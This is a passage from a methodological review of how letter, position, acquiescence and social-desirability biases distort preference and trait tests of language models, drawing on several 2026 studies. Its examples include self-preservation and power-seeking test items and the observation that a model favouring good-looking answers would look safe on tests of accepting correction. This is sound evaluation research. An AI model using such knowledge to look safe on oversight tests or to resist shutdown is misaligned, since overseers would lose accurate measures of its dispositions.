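Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. The options were marked with two letters drawn at random from the alphabet.

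One test was whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the language models' choices. Under the usual statistical models of this kind, a language model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 60% of the time should pick x over z at least 70% of the time. The language models broke this rule more often than noise could explain in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

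The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately, so neither can fully explain them. Letter bias is harder to rule out. According to the published procedure, they chose the letters at random once for each pair and kept them for every wording and order, so within one order an item always had the same letter when compared with the same alternative. Suppose a model slightly prefers x to y and y to z but strongly favours the letter "A". If z is labelled "A" when compared with x, the model may choose z and complete a cycle. Chawla and colleagues mention that the analysis could be repeated with fixed letters, but their controls cover only wording and order.

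They propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking. These predictions are better evidence than the cycles, because the random letters on some pairs can't help predict the choices on others. For the runaway car, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

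A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values, since some models also had more than one ranking of cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular cities.

An average of 50-50 can have at least three causes. A model that always answers "A" chooses option x 100% of the time in one order and never in the other. An indifferent model that picks at random chooses x about half the time in both orders, and so does a model that switches equally between two opposed rankings. Comparing the two orders reveals the first case but can't separate the other two. To help separate them, Chawla and colleagues' statistical model includes a separate probability that the language model chooses at random.

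### Do response styles make tests of different goals agree?

There is very little direct evidence. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give many models at least two tests of different goals, correlate the scores and estimate how much of the correlation remains without the response style. None of the studies in this section did that. Mazeika and colleagues compared each goal score with general ability, Chawla and colleagues compared rankings between models, and Tan and colleagues studied only two models in detail. Meyer and colleagues' results on risk-taking come closest, but they concern agreement between items of the same test.

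A bias towards a letter or position is unlikely to cause strong agreement between the wealth-seeking and power-seeking tests, because each puts the trait's answer first in roughly half its questions. It is also unlikely to cause strong agreement between scores based on both answer orders. It could well cause agreement between tests that keep the trait's answer under the same letter. A tendency to pick whichever answer looks good is harder to remove, because changing the letters or order does not affect it. Declining power and accepting correction both look good in an AI system, so a model with this tendency would appear safe on tests of both.

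## What do reversed items and counterbalancing reveal, and what do they miss?

Reversed items reveal a tendency to agree or disagree and largely cancel it in the total score. Counterbalancing does the same for a preference for a position or a letter. A good test needs both, because reversed items alone don't separate these biases from one another, and counterbalancing alone leaves acquiescence in the score. Neither method removes social desirability bias or a tendency to give extreme answers, and averaging over orders can hide a weak preference.

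### Two averages for each model

Meyer and colleagues estimate trait and style from a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items, F, and its average answer to the reverse-keyed items before recoding, R.

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

style = (F + R) / 2 − m

Here are the estimates for two imaginary models on a test of self-preservation with a five-point scale, so that the midpoint m is 3.

| Model | F | R | Trait | Style |
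|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Q | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |

On a test with no reversed items, both models would score 4.2. Model P also rejects the opposite statements, so its high score reflects the trait. Model Q agrees with nearly every statement in either direction, and is close to neutral on the trait.

The estimates don't require equal numbers of the two kinds of item. Researchers can rescore an unbalanced test by averaging each kind separately and giving the two averages equal weight, but the estimates will be less precise than those from a balanced test of the same length. If each answer has a noise variance of 1, the standard error of both estimates is 0.22 with ten items of each kind and 0.37 with eighteen forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. With only two reversed items, the result also depends heavily on their wording.

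All this assumes that reversed items are recoded correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested whether language models can stand in for 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item survey. In an earlier audit, they had recoded the employees' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. Correcting this left their main conclusion intact but changed the ranking of the models. In a balanced test, the same mistake would cancel out the trait and make the average m + b, so the test would measure only the style.

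### A test that crosses keying, order and letters

Testers can combine reversed items with counterbalancing to measure several biases at once. In this small test, an imaginary model sees two opposite statements, each with its options in four layouts. The table shows how often it chooses "agree".

| Options as printed | "I would try to stop anyone from switching me off" | "I would let my operators switch me off" |
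|---|---|---|
| A. agree; B. disagree | 86% | 66% |
| B. agree; A. disagree | 70% | 50% |
| A. disagree; B. agree | 64% | 44% |
| B. disagree; A. agree | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 75% | 55% |

Each effect comes from a different way of grouping the same eight numbers.

| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Half the difference between the two statements (75% and 55%) | 10 points |
| Agreement | Average of all eight answers (65%) minus 50% | 15 points |
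| Position | Half the difference between "agree" first (68%) and last (62%) | 3 points |
| Letter | Half the difference between "agree" as A (73%) and as B (57%) | 8 points |

A tester who used only the usual layout, in the first row, would still measure the trait correctly, since half the difference between 86% and 66% is 10 points. But acquiescence, position bias and label bias would be combined into a single lean of 26 points towards "A. agree". A tester who used all four layouts but only the first statement would overestimate the trait, because the average of 75% is 25 points above neutral and 15 of those points come from acquiescence. Counterbalancing the options can't remove acquiescence, because the model can choose "agree" in any position and under any label.

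The 15 points also include any preference for the word "agree". Separating that preference from a tendency to agree requires further questions, like those in which Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters.

Four of the eight prompts would have been enough here. If the tester shows the first statement only in the first and third layouts and the second statement only in the second and fourth, the same comparisons give 10, 15, 3 and 8 points. This works only if the effects simply add up. With all eight prompts, the tester can check whether they do, for example by comparing the letter effect on the two statements. They may not, since Tan and colleagues' steering vectors worked better with one letter on some tests and with the other letter on other tests. When answers come close to 0% or 100%, testers should compare log-odds instead of percentages, because a habit can change percentages only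 slightly near those limits. A real test would also need many pairs of statements. Showing both statements from ten pairs in all four layouts takes 80 prompts.

### Flipping the scale on every item or on half

Writing good opposites is hard, so researchers might prefer to keep the statements and reverse the scale. Meyer and colleagues' results rule out reversing it for every item, but the team hasn't tested reversing it for half. The next table shows how each version would affect the recoded scores of two neutral models, each with a habit that shifts its answers by one point on a five-point scale.

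| Habit | Normal scale | Every scale flipped | Half the scales flipped | Normal scale, half the statements reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours high numbers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Favours agreement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If a model favours high numbers, flipping every scale lowers all its item scores together, so two tests that both use the flipped scale could still correlate falsely. When only half the scales are flipped, this preference raises half the scores and lowers the other half, so its effect cancels out.

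Meyer and colleagues hope that flipping the response scale could separate bias from trait without new statements. But as the second row shows, a model that favours agreement chooses the "agree" end wherever it is, and only reversed statements correct its score. How well flipping would work therefore depends on whether models more often favour agreement or particular numbers or positions. Meyer and colleagues gave the models both versions of the scale, so their data could help to answer this. A model whose score changes between versions is following the numbers or their positions, while one whose score stays high may be following agreement or the trait.

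### Averaging over orders or modelling the order effect

For choices between two outcomes, the simplest correction is to ask in both orders and average. The alternative is to estimate the order effect and subtract it, much as PriDe does with letters. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for models that judge which of two texts is better. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores, and add a term for order:

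log-odds of choosing i over j = s(i) − s(j) + a × b

Here s is an option's score, b is the judge's preference for the first option, and a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second. In the earlier example, the model chose x over y 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, which gives log-odds of about 3 and −1. The preference for x is half their sum, or 1, and the preference for the first option is half their difference, or 2. Subtracting the order effect recovers the model's true rate of 73%, whereas averaging the two percentages gives 61%.

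Averages like this one also don't quite fit a single set of scores. If the same model prefers y to z as strongly as it prefers x to y, averaging gives 61% for both pairs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two figures predicts 71% for x over z, but averaging would give 74%. The error is small here, and a researcher who needs only a ranking can usually ignore it.

Modelling order has a clearer advantage when the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models, with every pair in both orders. For five order-sensitive models, they then kept mostly one order, swapping only 5% of the comparisons. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's preferences, while their method stayed stable. Unbalanced data can also arise by accident. Chawla and colleagues discard replies that don't name one of the two options and add up the rest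 over both orders. If a model gives more of these unusable replies in one order, the other order gets more weight.

Cai and colleagues also prove when the data can reveal the order effect. The comparisons must connect all the options, directly or through other options, and contain at least one loop in which the orders don't cancel. To check a loop, the researcher follows it from option to option, adding 1 when the option being left came first and subtracting 1 when it came second. The orders cancel if the total is zero. The shortest loop that works is one pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2.

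Comparing three options in pairs can reveal the order effect even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose x comes before y, y before z, and x before z, and the log-odds of choosing the first option are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0. The first two add up to 3.0, which includes the difference between x and z plus the order effect twice. The third includes the same difference but the order effect only once. Subtracting 2.0 from 3.0 therefore gives an order effect of 1.0.

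The condition fails if the first option in every question is an outcome that gives an AI power and the second is a neutral outcome. Every loop then cancels, and a preference for power produces exactly the same data as a preference for the first option, however many such questions the test includes.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) write in *JEV versus LLMs* that a design with a single order can't identify the position effect. Cai and colleagues prove that it sometimes can, but only if one set of scores and one constant order effect describe all of a model's choices. Chawla and colleagues' evidence for several rankings in one model casts doubt on the assumption of a single set of scores, and Denney and DiGiuseppe's own results cast doubt on the assumption of a constant order effect.

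JEV is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One task was to pick which of two survey respondents had explained interest rates more knowledgeably, and JEV favoured the second explanation by 3.6 percentage points on average. Another was to pick which of two people was more uncertain about a breach of the US debt ceiling, and JEV showed almost no preference for either position. The order effect on the interest-rate task depended on JEV's confidence.

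| Probability of JEV's choice | Pairs whose winner changed with the order | Average pull towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 36.6% | 11.0 points |
| 50–70% | 11.5% | 7.2 points |
| 70–85% | 1.4% | 2.6 points |
| 85–95% | 0.03% | 0.8 points |
| Above 95% | 0% | 0.05 points |

(The first row is possible because JEV could also call a tie.) A constant b predicts some of this decline, because the same shift in log-odds moves a 90% answer less than a 60% one. But a shift that moves a 60% answer by 7.2 points should move a 90% answer by about 2.7, and the observed pull at 90% was only 0.8. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports that position bias is concentrated on choices between options of similar value. A single order term is therefore only an approximation, and asking about every pair in both orders is safer when practical.

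### How many orders are enough?

Reversing the order sometimes changes individual choices but barely affects the overall scores. Denney and DiGiuseppe calculated a knowledge score for each of 1,402 explanations, once from JEV's choices in the original order and once from its choices in the reversed order. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.982, although 8.8% of the individual choices changed. Repeating identical prompts changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of these changes were due to order. They had little effect on the scores because each explanation took part in about twenty comparisons and the changes came almost entirely from close pairs.

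*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. GPT-4o-mini wrote an argument from a given position on a five-point scale, then read the argument in a separate conversation and tried to identify the position. It succeeded 57.0% of the time with the options in the usual order, 58.4% in reverse order and 56.9% on average across five random orders. Both studies asked about texts that really differed. Their results don't carry over to questions on which a model has almost no preference, or to models with much stronger answering habits.

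With more than two options, testing every order soon takes many runs, since five options have 120 orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured how many orders are useful when a model scores a text against a rubric, a list that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Choosing a score from the list is a multiple-choice question, so position can affect it. They tested six open models, using ten orders in which each score appeared twice in every position.

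On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first, and the larger GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no preference. Averaging over ten orders brought the models' scores closer to people's ratings than repeating one order ten times, and the difference was significant in 8 of 12 comparisons. The gain was most reliable for models with strong biases. For models that benefited, about two thirds of the improvement came with the first three orders and 85% with the first five. Repeating one fixed order ten times produced only 8% of that improvement. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set.

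Xu and colleagues use the comparison with the repeated order to try to separate the removal of bias from the averaging of noise. It doesn't separate them well, because they turned random sampling off and the repeated runs were nearly identical. Different orders could improve the scores by averaging out small, unsystematic reactions to the layout as well as by cancelling bias. Either way, running different orders is more useful to testers than repeating the same one.

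The average agreement with people's ratings also does not show changes in individual decisions. When the judges ranked four competing texts, averaging over orders changed the winner in 15 to 41% of cases compared with the fixed order. This happened even with GPT-OSS 120B, whose overall lean was very small. Asking the models to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias. Showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

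Shuffling the scores didn't address a second effect, caused by the order of the criteria. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, their order changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 points. Questionnaires that show a model many items together may have the same problem, so testers should also shuffle the items or present each in a new conversation.

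Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the text's quality, the effect of each position and a judge's leniency, which is its tendency to give certain scores wherever they appear. Shuffling cancels only the position effect in the average score. Leniency remains, as acquiescence does when testers shuffle the options of a test with no reversed items.

### Are reversed items really opposites?

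The estimates of trait and style assume that a reversed item measures the same trait in the opposite direction, but few pairs of statements do this exactly. A model might disagree with both statements about the off switch because it thinks it can neither stop its operators nor give them permission. If it answers 2 to both, the formulas give a neutral trait and a style of −1, so an honest answer looks like nay-saying. Differences in meaning between the two halves of a test can inflate the apparent response style.

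Research on people also gives reasons to be cautious about reversed items. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to writing questionnaires, warns that a negated statement isn't the exact opposite of the original and that "not" is especially likely to confuse people. Reversed items can also group together in statistical analyses, so that one trait looks like two. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which correlations between positive and negative wordings of the same content were only poor to moderate (0.35 to 0.76). In another study it cites, as many as 53% of pupils in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negative items.

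Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, go further and advise against reversing items at all. They analysed the answers of 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease to a questionnaire with ten items about fatigue, such as "I feel tired", and ten about fitness, such as "I feel fit". They compared pairs of items that had nearly the same content but opposite directions with pairs that had the same direction but slightly different content. If only content affected the answers, the opposite-direction pairs should correlate more strongly. After recoding, the correlations averaged 0.63 for the opposite-direction pairs and 0.65 for the same-direction pairs. For each kind of pair, about 5% of answers differed by three points or more.

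Van Sonderen and colleagues blame inattention and confusion, and recommend ten items worded in one direction. But acquiescence would produce the same correlations, because it makes answers to items worded in the same direction more alike and answers to items worded in opposite directions less alike. A test without reversed items would contain fewer contradictions mainly because people would have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

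Reversed items expose acquiescence and cancel its effect on the total score, but they don't prevent it, since an acquiescent person agrees with the reversed items as well. They also don't show why someone gave contradictory answers. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* lists inattention, acquiescence and difficulty in working out the right answer, all of which lead people to agree with both "I feel sad most of the time" and "I usually feel happy".

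With models, testers can rule out some of these causes. A model that sees each item in a new conversation can't carry an answer over from the previous item, as a bored patient might. Testers can also word reversed items with antonyms instead of "not". Meyer and colleagues' results barely changed when they dropped the reversed items that contained negations.

The lower consistency of balanced tests, which Meyer and colleagues also found in people, doesn't necessarily mean that reversed items are flawed. If response style accounts for 9 to 16% of the stable differences between people, removing it should lower the average correlation between items by about the same proportion, even if the reversed items confuse nobody. Meyer and colleagues suggest that all-forward tests may make people look more consistent than they are. Some of the decline probably comes from confusion or from reversed items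 that aren't exact opposites of the forward ones, but the data don't show how much.

The guide's advice to use reversed items sparingly is poor advice for tests of models like those in Meyer and colleagues' panel. If only three of twenty items are reversed, the keying imbalance is still 0.7, and a strong response style will dominate the score. The advice may suit tests of people, whose response styles are fairly weak.

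### What averaging and balance leave hidden

Averaging over orders can hide how many answers depended on content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. In 27 runs that tested both orders, the share of pairs that position alone decided ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Each of these pairs counts once for each text, which pulls the average towards 50%.

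Suppose two models choose the model-written text in 80% of the pairs that they decide by content. If position decides 40% of the first model's pairs, its overall share is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If position decides 80% of the second model's pairs, its share is 56%. This gap comes entirely from position bias, though it looks like a difference in preference. If a second test uses the same format, the first model will also have the more extreme score on it, so some false correlation between the tests can survive counterbalancing.

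Testers can expose this by reporting both the share of pairs decided by position and the preference among the remaining pairs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, leaving out the pairs decided by position changed a model's share by 14.5 points on average and by up to 42.4 points. The remaining pairs tend to be easier, so their average may overstate how strong a preference is in general.

A 50-50 average may mean that a model is indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues assume, or that it has a habit that hides a weak preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models report indifference directly by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a set of moral dilemmas. It reports how often models choose these options and leaves those answers out of the rankings. However, the published prompt always lists "Equal" as option C and "Depends" as option D. A model that avoids the last letters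 would seem more decisive than it is, so these options need counterbalancing too.

Reversed items can't distinguish a trait from a habit that also moves the answers to opposite statements in opposite directions, such as a tendency to give extreme answers. A model with a trait level of 4 and no other habit would answer 4 and 2 to a pair of opposite statements. If it exaggerates, it answers 5 and 1, and the formulas give a trait of 5 and a style of 0. Liu and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in nine models, which turned "agree" into "agree strongly" or "disagree" into "disagree strongly" more often than the reverse. Shuffling the options made no real difference. They also asked nine people to read 100 arguments by GPT-5.4 on one proposition. Their majority verdict never turned a "disagree" argument into "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently did, so at least some of the exaggeration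 came from how the model chose its answer.

Social desirability also moves the answers to opposite statements in opposite directions, so balanced keying doesn't remove it. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found in GPT-4 remained substantial whichever way they keyed the items. Testers could reduce the problem by making models choose between two replies that look equally good. But people would first have to rate how good each reply looks, as Plisiecki and colleagues' interns did for questionnaire items.
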